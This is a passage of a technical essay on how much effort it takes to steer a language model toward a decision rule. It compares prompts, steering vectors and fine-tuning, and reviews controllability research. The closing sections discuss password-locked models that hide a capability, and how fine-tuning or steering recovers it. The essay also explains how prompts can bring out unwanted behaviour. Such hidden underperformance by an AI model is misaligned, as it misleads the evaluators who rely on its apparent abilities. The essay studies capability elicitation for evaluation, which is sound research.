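They tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. All three had been through *pre-training*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but not *post-training*, the later stages that turn it into an assistant. The models initially solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%.

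Further gains required much longer programs. The same model reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small photograph, and longer programs hardly improved on that. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which is based on overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as "use only lowercase", the models needed programs of a little over 10 million bits to reach their best performance.

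Prompts were the best programs under the shortest length limits, training on a subset of the data was best under intermediate limits, and adapters were best under the longest. A comparison at one length limit therefore can't settle which technique is strongest, because prompting may win only when the limit is short.

Post-training greatly reduced the program length needed. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, and SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion, or 6 gigabytes. Afterwards, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further improvement in either model. Part of the reduction may be because the post-training data already included material related to both GSM8K and IFEval, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge, which would leave less information for the program to supply.

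Short program lengths can also mislead, because for prompting methods the script alone takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was a prompt, as its position on the curve suggests, the prompt itself took only about 650 bits. With the script included, prompts of 300 and 600 bits would look almost equally long, although one contains twice as much information. Reporting the script separately would be better for comparing techniques on the same rule.

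A more serious limitation is that these tasks test ability rather than preference. Developers want every model to solve mathematics problems, and pre-training text contains many solutions. Nobody has trained models to prefer small apartments with long commutes. The results show that a short program can often bring out an ability the model already has, but not that an equally short one could make it follow an arbitrary trade-off.

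### How long is a steering vector?

Similar arithmetic gives the length of a steering vector in bits, though Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test steering vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations at each layer are a list of 4,096 numbers, so a steering vector stored at 16 bits per number takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and picking one of them takes about 17 bits, so a 40-token prompt takes about 40 × 17 = 680 bits, or less after compression. By this count, one vector is as long as about 96 such prompts. These lengths are illustrative and don't measure how well either intervention works.

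*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector for each layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. The vectors raised the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 74.2% for a small LoRA adapter and 76.5% for full fine-tuning. The vectors for all 32 layers total about 2.1 million bits, which is large compared with a prompt but about 1/60,000 the size of a complete set of new parameters.

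Counting 16 bits per number probably overstates how much a vector can do. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to make a frozen model reproduce a given text. Llama-3.1-8B could recover up to 1,568 tokens from one vector, almost without error. By their count, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits, 7% of the 65,536 available. Their vectors replaced an input token, and one added at a middle layer might carry more or less. Model parameters also seem to store fewer bits than the 16-bit count implies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

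A short program can also generate a steering vector. Activation Addition builds its vector from one pair of prompts. If each prompt has five tokens, the program needs 170 bits for the prompts, 5 to choose one of 32 layers and 16 for the steering strength, which makes 191 bits plus the script. Task complexity is defined by the *shortest* program, so this total replaces the vector's nominal length of 65,536 bits. The nominal length applies only if there is no shorter way to reconstruct the vector, for example from the contrasts averaged to make it.

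Adapters can also be short. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built an adapter with 13 trainable numbers, which take 208 bits. The numbers set the mix of fixed random changes to the model's parameters, and a program can regenerate those changes, so they don't need to be stored. Training the 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions raised it to only 83%. The size of the gain from reinforcement learning is uncertain, because another table in the paper, with baselines from earlier work, lists the same model at 88.2% before training and 91.8% after.

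Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, such as by writing longer solutions. They also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found a similar pattern across a wider range of tasks. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one, but closing 95% of it took thousands or tens of thousands.

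### Why most rules have no short program

No model, however good, can learn every rule from a short instruction, because there are more possible rules than short instructions.

There are 2ⁿ possible rules for answering n apartment pairs, one for each set of answers, but only 2ᵇ − 1 programs shorter than b bits. If the model always gives its most likely answer, each program produces one set of answers, so programs that short can produce fewer than 2ᵇ rules. For 1,000 pairs, programs under 990 bits can produce fewer than one in a thousand of the possible rules. Most rules need about n bits, which is about as many as it takes to list the answers.

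Accepting some mistakes helps, but not as much as one might hope. With 20 pairs, a program's answers agree on at least 18 with 211 different rules: one that matches exactly, 20 that differ on one pair and 190 that differ on two. Covering all 1,048,576 rules would then take at least 4,970 programs. For large n, the number of rules within 10% of a given set of answers is about 2^(0.47n), so the programs must satisfy

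2ᵇ × 2^(0.47n) ≥ 2ⁿ, which gives b ≥ 0.53n

More generally, if ε is the share of mistakes allowed, most rules need about (1 − H(ε))n bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). Matching 75% of the answers takes about 0.19n bits. Matching 50% takes at most one bit, because either "always A" or "always B" will match at least half of them.

The argument applies to prompts, adapters and steering vectors, and to every model. On 10,000 pairs, reaching 90% agreement with most rules would take about 5,300 bits. A 40-token prompt has at most 680, so for nearly all rules, no prompt of that length can reach 90% agreement. Fine-tuning can supply many more bits, but still a finite number. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) assumes that, at limited precision, the number of distinguishable models grows at most exponentially with the number of parameters. A better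 model can change which rules have short programs, but most rules still can't have one.

This is why a measure of alignability has to name a family of rules. One such family is weighted sums of five attributes, with whole-number weights from −100 to 100, as in a rounded version of Plunkett and colleagues' design. There are 201⁵, or about 328 billion, sets of weights, so picking one takes 39 bits, however many apartment pairs the rule applies to. A program that already contains a description of the family needs only those 39 bits to specify the rule.

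Specifying a rule doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. Suppose a fixed instruction plus 39 bits works for every rule with ordinary weights, but some rules with odd weights require thousands of bits of training data. The extra length would then be a useful measure of how hard those rules are for the model to follow, because it can't be due to the difficulty of specifying them.

The 39 bits also give a rough lower limit on the number of examples needed to learn the weights. A choice between two apartments provides at most one bit on average, and much less if the answer was obvious. Plunkett and colleagues' 50 choices per character could identify one set of weights among 328 billion only if almost every choice halved the remaining possibilities. Randomly drawn pairs won't do that, so some error in the recovered weights was unavoidable.

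### Counting examples

In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) measured prompts in training examples, before researchers measured them in bits. They fine-tuned two versions of RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) on growing amounts of data. One version filled in a blank at the end of a written prompt, while the other had no prompt and chose a label using a newly added output layer, called a *head*. They then plotted each version's accuracy against the number of training examples. The horizontal gap between the two curves shows how many more examples the version without the prompt needed to reach the same accuracy. Le Scao and Rush averaged this gap over the accuracies that both versions reached.

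On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, it was worth about 750. On WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompt was worth −424 examples, meaning it made performance worse. The wording of the answers made little difference on MNLI. When Le Scao and Rush replaced words like "yes" and "no" with random first names, the prompt was still worth about 3,350 examples.

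Both versions involved fine-tuning, so these figures don't show how many training examples could replace a prompt used without fine-tuning. The method would also work for that comparison, and researchers have since estimated how many shots match a given steering strength.

Measuring effort by the number of examples favours written instructions, which contain no examples and so count as zero effort. This is reasonable when labelled choices are scarce and somebody can state the rule. It is less useful for comparing techniques, because a long, carefully tested prompt and a single sentence both count as zero. It also treats all examples alike, although a choice between two closely matched apartments is much more informative than a choice where one apartment is better in every way.

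Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting what the model absorbs from the examples instead. During the first pass through the data, they record how badly the model predicts each label just before training on it. Then they subtract what the same number of new labels would cost the trained model:

excess description length = Σ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (average loss on new examples after training)

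With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. If a model's loss per answer falls from 1 bit to 0.2 bits over training, and averages 0.6 bits across the 50 training examples, the model has absorbed 50 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 20 bits. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and finds that a few bits in one example are sometimes enough for a model to reach much of its best performance. This happens when the model already has the ability, since teaching it a new one takes orders of magnitude more bits.

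For a rule without any pattern, excess description length and program length give opposite results. Listing n random answers takes a program of about n bits, but the excess description length is zero on average because those answers don't help the model with a new pair. Program length is the better measure of effort because it includes the bits needed for memorising, while excess description length is better for judging whether a model has learned a rule at all. But excess description length requires a training run, and Donoway and colleagues point out that it changes with the training algorithm, so it can't put a written prompt on the same scale.

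### Divergence from the baseline

Another way to compare interventions is by how much they change the model's output. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the baseline gives answer i probability qᵢ and the altered model gives it pᵢ, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* because two steering vectors of the same length can have very different effects. They add vectors just before the model's final layer and prove that, for small vectors, the divergence (in natural logarithms) is about half the variance of the resulting logit changes, weighted by the baseline probabilities. A vector that raises every logit equally has no effect, however long it is. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026)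 also measures divergence from the unsteered output, but with p and q exchanged, and uses it to choose steering strengths at which different methods disturb the model equally.

Divergence is a much better unit than raw steering strength, and an evaluator could also apply it to a prompt or a fine-tuned model. But it has a serious flaw as a limit on the effort used to move a model toward a decision rule. When there are only two answers, the divergence on each pair depends only on the probability of A before and after. Raising the chance of the target's answer from 50% to 98% gives a divergence of 0.86 bits, and raising it from 2% to 98% gives 5.4 bits, whether the evaluator used a sentence or a week of training. A limit on divergence is therefore mostly a limit on movement, which makes targets near the baseline easier to reach. It would be more useful to measure divergence on *unrelated* prompts,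 where any change is a side effect.

### Compute

Computation is closer to what people usually mean by effort, but the ranking of the three methods depends on how often people will use the result. The table below uses an invented case with an 8-billion-parameter model, 50 apartment choices of 60 tokens each, and three passes through the data for fine-tuning. It measures computation as the number of tokens the model could have read with the same amount of work, and counts training on one token as reading three. Program lengths leave out the script and compression.

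| Intervention | Program length | Examples | Work in advance | Extra work per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, 40 tokens | 680 bits | 0 | none | 40 tokens |
| 50 choices as shots | 51,000 bits | 50 | none | 3,000 tokens |
| Smallest ordinary LoRA adapter | 48 million bits | 50 | 27,000 tokens | almost none |
| Steering vector from 50 contrasts | 65,536 bits | 50 | 6,000 tokens | almost none |

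The adapter's length is based on Morris and colleagues' figure of 3 million parameters for the smallest standard LoRA on a Llama model of this size. A program that stored the 50 choices and repeated the training would need about 51,000 bits, the same number as the shots.

For a single query, the written instruction takes the least computation. The adapter takes less total computation than the few-shot examples after nine queries, and less than the instruction after 675. Many services store and reuse the computation for a repeated prompt, which would raise both numbers. If all three techniques work equally well, prompting therefore takes less computation for occasional use, and fine-tuning or steering takes less for heavy use.

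An intervention can also be short but take a lot of computation to produce. The 13-number adapter is shorter than the 40-token instruction, but training it on GSM8K meant generating about 90,000 solutions, with four for each of 7,500 problems, repeated three times. Judged by program length alone, it would rank among the interventions that take the least effort. An evaluator should therefore limit both program length and computation, and count the computation used to search for a prompt or a steering strength as well as that used for training.

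## Can it be established which targets are within reach?

Some targets might be out of reach however an evaluator uses a limited budget of effort to move a model. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs can bring a system into a desired state, has precise definitions for this problem. Engineers can use a car's equations of motion to calculate which speeds the throttle can produce. A language model is too complicated for such a calculation, so Cheng and colleagues estimate what it can reach by trying many inputs and recording the results. Their framework, GenCtrl, needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so in principle it works for any kind of input.

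### Reachable and controllable sets

In GenCtrl, a conversation begins at a *starting point*, such as an opening message. The user adds inputs, the model replies, and a fixed formula or classifier turns each reply into a measurement, such as its length. The *reachable set* of a starting point contains every measurement that some permitted input can produce from there. The *controllable set* contains the measurements reachable from every starting point.

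A single unusual opening message can exclude a measurement from the controllable set, so Cheng and colleagues also define a relaxed version. The *α-controllable set* contains the measurements that can be reached from at least a fraction 1 − α of the possible openings. (This α is not steering strength.) In their example, there are four possible openings, and the user asks for a sentence of length 1 to 10. Lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 can each be reached from exactly three of the openings. With α = 0.25, these four lengths make up the relaxed set, but none of them is in the strict one.

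*Coverage* is the share of all possible measurements that the controllable set contains, which is 4/10 in this example. An output counts as covered if any input produces it, even an unobvious one. *Calibration* is how closely the output matches the request. The two can differ greatly. When Cheng and colleagues asked the image generators FLUX-s and SDXL for pictures with a given colour saturation, the pictures covered the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Alignability is closer to coverage, because its definition allows any intervention within the budget, including oddly worded prompts.

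### How many attempts are enough?

To estimate a reachable set, the evaluator sorts the possible measurements into N bins and draws m inputs at random. If a bin comes up with probability at least p on each attempt, all m attempts miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any of N such bins is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping that chance below δ requires

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

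and m must also be at least N. With ten bins and p and δ both at 0.05, this is log 0.005 / log 0.95 = 103.3, so the evaluator needs 104 attempts. The bound holds for any model. In a check with the language model Gemma3-4B, about 40 attempts were enough in practice.

To estimate the controllable set, the evaluator repeats this from k random starting points and keeps only the bins reached from all of them. A bin that fewer than 1 − α of starting points can reach survives all k rounds with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. Cheng and colleagues derive

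k ≥ log(εδ) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits the total weight of the bins kept by mistake and δ is the chance of exceeding that limit. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the result is 50.3, so the evaluator needs 51 starting points. Together with 104 attempts from each, that makes 5,304 conversations.

These settings guarantee only about 7% confidence overall (0.95 × 0.95⁵¹), because each of the 51 reachable sets has its own 5% chance of being incomplete. One way to guarantee 95% is to use 57 starting points and 195 attempts from each, for about 11,100 conversations. The GenCtrl software searches for the combination that needs the fewest conversations.

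The procedure is also stricter than the relaxed definition. An output reachable from 95% of starting points belongs to the α-controllable set when α = 0.1, but it would remain in the estimate after 51 rounds only about 7% of the time. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate includes everything in the α-controllable set, but this is true only for outputs reachable from every starting point. A model may therefore be found not fully controllable because some outputs could not be reached from a few starting points. Reporting the share of starting points that reached each bin would be more informative.

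### Asking for a given level of formality

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models to write a story with a randomly chosen formality between 0 and 1. A classifier scored each reply. If the score missed the target, the model received an automatic message with its score, the target and a request to try again, for up to five turns. Another model wrote the conversation openings used as starting points. The settings were α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and p = 0.05, with an overall confidence of 95% and a tolerance of 0.1 on the formality scale.

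Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all of them leaned toward formal text. When the first message included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, five examples and a single turn gave better coverage than five turns of feedback without examples, but for SmolLM3-3B, feedback helped more.

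Qwen3-4B usually copied the example closest to the requested formality and changed a few words. Asked for 25.65% formality, it first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After feedback, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. The same method failed when the target was 96.31%. The model's first reply scored 99.72%, and its later replies, which kept rewording a polite request to go to "the designated location", all scored at least 99.6%.

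Coverage rose with size across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples. Calibration improved most among the smallest models but was still poor at 14 billion, where the average error was about 0.25, compared with the 0.33 that would be expected from replies with random formality.

### The best model depends on the task

No model had the best coverage on every task. With five examples, Qwen3-4B had full coverage for formality but only 0.07 for writing a sentence with a given average word length. It often wrote stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Gemma3-4B reached 0.61 on the same task and SmolLM3-3B 0.18. Gemma3-4B also had the best coverage for strings of a given number of characters, at 0.80, but unlike Qwen3-4B, it did not reach full coverage when asked for an even or odd number.

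Sampling replies at random instead of always taking the most likely token did not change the overall pattern. These are small models, and current frontier models would probably do much better on such simple requests. The variation between tasks is more likely to matter for decision rules. A good score for moving a model along one dimension, such as formality, is weak evidence of how well it would move along another.

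### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the distribution of inputs that the evaluator chose. In the formality experiment, these were fixed templates with a number filled in. An output that the templates produce less than 5% of the time counts as unreachable, even if a prompt such as "write this as a legal contract" would produce it every time. The guarantee also depends on the distribution of starting points and the choice of measurement. Cheng and colleagues deliberately used openings unrelated to formality. For the apartment rules, some openings, such as an earlier instruction to save money, might conflict with the target, which could lower coverage.

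*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews changes to prompts, parameters and activations as forms of control. GenCtrl's formulas would stay the same for all three, but the evaluator would need a different distribution of inputs for each.

For steering, the inputs would be combinations of a vector, a layer and a strength. Most vectors in random directions would have little to do with apartments, so the estimated reachable set would be a poor guide to what steering can do. It would be better to build vectors from contrasts for many different rules and draw strengths from a range where the model stays coherent. Steering also allows finer adjustments, because varying the strength continuously can produce a continuous range of probabilities for the answer "A", whereas a finite set of prompts can produce only finitely many.

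*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions about how models are trained, almost surely no prompt can produce the same activation as steering. The paper also tests an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations it caused. The algorithm worked on ordinary activations in three small models but failed at the first token for every steered prompt. Very different activations can still lead to the same choice, so these results don't show that steering can produce choices that prompting can't. To find that out, the evaluator has to compare the sets of choices that each method can produce.

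For fine-tuning, each input would be a training set, so each attempt would require a training run. Doing 11,100 runs would rarely be practical, but the evaluator can test the same trained model from every starting point. With a slightly more cautious confidence calculation, about 200 runs would then be enough for ten bins.

### Bins for decision rules

A measurement for decision rules has to describe how the model chooses across many cases. The answer to one apartment pair would give only two bins, and reaching both would show only that the model can print either letter. The full pattern of answers to 20 pairs would give over a million bins. The fitted attribute weights are a more natural choice, but the number of bins still grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If the evaluator divides the range of each weight into ten intervals, there are 10 bins for one attribute, 100 for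 two and 100,000 for five.

The value of p also has to fall. The probabilities of all bins add up to 1, so at most 20 of them can each have a probability of 0.05. To cover all N bins, p can be no higher than 1/N, and it can equal 1/N only if the inputs produce every bin equally often. The following table uses p = 1/N and δ = 0.05.

| Attributes | Bins | Attempts from each starting point |
|---|---|---|
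| 1 | 10 | 51 |
| 2 | 100 | 757 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9,899 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1.45 million |

Each attempt requires many choices, because the weights are estimated by regression. At 50 choices per attempt, the last row requires more than 72 million choices for a single starting point. Ignoring the overall scale of the weights reduces the number of bins about as much as dropping one attribute would. The number also falls if the weights tend to move together, because some combinations then never occur. If the evaluator records only whether each of the five weights is positive or negative, there are 32 bins, and 204 attempts are enough. That would show whether the model can be made to prefer high rent, but not how much extra rent it would accept for a larger apartment.

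Testing targets one at a time takes far fewer attempts than covering every bin, because the evaluator aims at each target directly. The evaluator draws a rule at random from a family, applies interventions designed for that rule, and records whether the model agrees with the rule on at least 90% of new pairs. If the interventions succeed for all of 100 randomly drawn rules, the evaluator can be 95% confident that they would succeed for at least 97% of the rules in that family, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05.

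### Searching for the right prompt

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) also sampled targets in *What's the Magic Word?*, treating prompts as control inputs. They gave the model a short Wikipedia passage and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a single target token the most likely next token. They call a model *k-ε controllable* on a dataset if prompts of up to k tokens can reach all but a share ε of the dataset's targets.

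One search algorithm built prompts of one to three tokens step by step, and another used the model's gradients to decide which tokens to replace in longer prompts. When the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time on Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. It succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. When targets were spread evenly from the most to the least likely tokens, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7B.

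So likely tokens were easier to reach, but among the evenly drawn tokens that the search reached, unlikely ones needed prompts about as short as likely ones did. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. Random sampling would almost never find such a prompt, because Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ four-token prompts. A specially constructed prompt may therefore reach an output that GenCtrl rules out for ordinary requests.

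These results concern only one output for one passage at a time. A decision rule needs a single prompt that makes the model answer correctly on every apartment pair, and a prompt that forces the answer "A" on one pair may force it on all of them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that when the prompt is much longer than the task, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer to all queries that share a length and a last token. Adding text to the prompt can therefore make the answer depend less on the facts of the case.

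A failed search doesn't show that no prompt exists, so the percentages are lower limits. (Researchers can check how often a search misses by hiding a known ability in a model.) To rule targets out, Bhargava and colleagues turned to the mathematics of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. They split the output of one attention layer into a part that comes from the prompt and a part that comes from the passage. If the passage pushes the output too far away from the desired direction, a short prompt can't cancel the push. Specifically, the target is out of reach if

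size of the unwanted component from the passage > k × γ

where k is the number of prompt tokens. The value of γ depends on the layer's parameters, the passage and the largest allowed size of a token's vector. The right-hand side grows with k, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs out of reach. The theorem covers a single attention layer, whereas a language model has dozens, with other nonlinear operations between them. It can't rule out a particular answer from a complete model, let alone a decision rule.

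There is probably no efficient general method for establishing which targets are within reach. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete. A proposed prompt is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that always determines whether a suitable one exists. This is a worst-case result, so the answer could still be easy to find for many models and targets.

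Yu and colleagues also proved that, if the permitted prompt length depends only on the length of the answers, then for some sets of questions no fixed transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers. This agrees with the earlier counting argument that most rules need about as many bits as it takes to list their answers. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that one specially constructed finite transformer can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. The two results are consistent because the prompts in the 2024 proof can be long enough to describe the function.

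### Which behaviours can a prompt bring out?

Another line of theory tries to predict reachability from the model's baseline. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of two components, one that shows the unwanted behaviour and one that doesn't:

P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊

Here w is the share of the unwanted component before any prompt. Text that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ makes the model behave more like P₋, because the model predicts a continuation that fits the preceding text.

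Suppose the component that follows the odd apartment rule has a share of one in a million, and that component is twice as likely as the other to make each example choice in the prompt. After 20 examples, the odds have grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, so the two components are about equally likely. After 27, the odds are about 134 to 1 in favour of that rule. A pair on which the two components make the same choice wouldn't change the odds.

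Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough to bring the model's behaviour within ε of that of the unwanted component:

L = [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / D

D is the average amount by which each sentence raises the log odds of P₋. Making w a thousand times smaller adds only 6.9 to the numerator, so a short prompt may be enough even for a rare behaviour. Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/w) at 18 to 30 and D at 5 to 20 for the language models they studied. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of two to seven sentences.

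The researchers couldn't extract the true components from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and prompted the original with text the copy had generated. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, as they had estimated. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiment supports the predicted pattern, but the fine-tuned copy is only a stand-in for whatever components the model has.

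The theorem requires the component to keep the same share w over texts of any length, and its text to remain distinguishable from that of the rest of the model. This is more than having a positive probability, although the theorem is often read as meaning that a prompt can bring out any behaviour that has one. Suppose a model answers every apartment question by tossing a coin, whatever came before, so that no number of examples would change its behaviour. It gives n correct answers in a row under the odd rule a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. A component that always followed the rule would keep this probability at w or above, but 2⁻ⁿ eventually falls below any positive w, so the model has no such component.

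Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained model as a predictor that starts with a probability for each possible task and updates these probabilities as it processes the prompt. If the target is a single task covered by the training data, a long enough prompt can bring an ideal predictor's probability for that task close to 1. Prompts may also fail if the target is substantially new or a mixture of several tasks.

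Genewein and colleagues trained small networks to predict coin flips, with every possible bias equally common in training. A prompt could adapt the networks to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, but no prompt could adapt them optimally to a coin that was equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. More flips narrow a network's estimate to a single bias, so a prompt can't keep the estimate split between two. Even *soft prompts*, which are vectors optimised by training instead of ordinary tokens, couldn't overcome this limit, but fine-tuning the networks' weights could. A prompt might likewise fail to make a model behave like a customer who is equally likely to be a bargain hunter or a luxury buyer, even if prompts can make it imitate either one. Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to say which tasks are new to a frontier model, since its training data is so broad.

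Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that activation steering can produce the desired behaviour under certain conditions if the vector is strong enough. The main condition is that the change in the model's final layer separates desired from undesired answers by a fixed margin. The log odds of a desired answer then rise by at least a fixed amount for each unit of steering strength. They estimate this amount at between 0.2 and 6. Raising the probability of the desired answer from 25% to 90% would therefore take a strength of at most about 0.5 at the highest estimate and 16 at the lowest.

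Stronger steering also makes the model worse at answering other questions. If steering adds random noise to unrelated answers, this loss grows roughly with the square of the strength, at least while the strength is small. Doubling the strength would then double the gain in log odds but cause about four times the loss.

A vector that pushes toward the same letter on every apartment pair doesn't meet the condition on the final layer, and increasing its strength will only make the model choose that letter more often.

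## Does a failed attempt show that a target is out of reach?

Suppose an evaluator tries five prompts, three steering vectors and one training run, and the best makes a model agree with the odd apartment rule on 70% of new pairs. The model's alignability within that budget is at least about 70%. It could be much higher, because the prompts may have been badly worded, the vectors may have gone into the wrong layer, or the training run may have had too few examples. One good answer among many samples proves that the model can produce it, but failing to find one, even in many samples, doesn't prove that it can't. Statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of input the evaluator tried.

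*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between *exhibiting* an ability and *possessing* it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, it could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. It is hard to show that a model doesn't possess an ability, since there may always be a better prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models for which they already knew whether the ability was present.

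### Models with a known hidden ability

They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two kinds of example. If the prompt contained a password, the model learned to answer as well as it could. Otherwise, it learned to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to get the good answers back without using the password. Accuracy with the password shows what the model can do, so they could tell when a method had missed something. The usual score is the share of the gap that a method closes:

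recovery = (accuracy after the intervention − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy)

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Apartment choices are also single letters, so failing to instil a rule with a handful of them would be weak evidence that the rule is out of reach. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, accuracy usually stayed well below the level reached with the password, however many demonstrations were used.

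Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, was less reliable. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and trained on its 64 best attempts from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code. Results on mathematics were worse, even though the model had the ability there too, because the locked model imitated one that hardly ever solved a problem and so produced few good attempts to learn from. This shortage is less of a problem when there are only two possible answers, unless the model picks the wrong one almost every time.

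These locks may be easier to undo than natural obstacles. In a toy experiment with small networks, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. The locks also hide abilities rather than decision rules, and the training that installed them gave the models practice in those abilities. A model that has never followed the odd apartment rule could be harder to move.

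### When steering seemed to fail

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared techniques on locked models. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, it found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but activation steering could not. Le and colleagues tried again with a different kind of steering. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation. They instead set the activation's position along a chosen direction to a fixed value:

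h ← h − (h · v)v + t\*v

Here v is a direction of length 1 that separates locked from unlocked activations, h · v is the current position along it, and t\* is the average position when the model is unlocked. The experiment covered eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, tested on multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | Recovery across the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Set the position to the unlocked value | 94% to 101% |
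| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% |
| Set the position to zero | 6% to 101% |
| Add random noise to the parameters | 0% to 3% |

Recovery above 100% means slightly higher accuracy than with the password.

The earlier attempt may have failed partly because unlocking happens suddenly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average position was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As Le and colleagues moved the position between the two, accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply about 61% of the way along, and then levelled off. An evaluator who stopped at 40% would have seen almost no effect and could have concluded that steering doesn't work on this model. A slope fitted at low steering strengths would be just as misleading.

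The choice of layers made a similar difference. Le and colleagues used an algorithm to select five layers one at a time, each time adding the layer that brought the locked model's answers closest to the unlocked model's. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering these layers recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 75% for five random layers and none for the worst five, using the same directions each time. Steering more layers didn't necessarily help. On Llama-3-8B, the selected five recovered 100% of the gap, while steering every candidate layer recovered 45%.

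However, Le and colleagues used the password to obtain the unlocked activations, although two to five examples per condition were enough. In one test, a reference obtained without any password recovered only about 28% of the gap, while a few unlocked examples from another subject recovered about 90%. Their result therefore shows that a successful steering intervention exists, which is what alignability requires, but not that an evaluator without the password would find it. Fine-tuning didn't need the password, though it did need correct answers.

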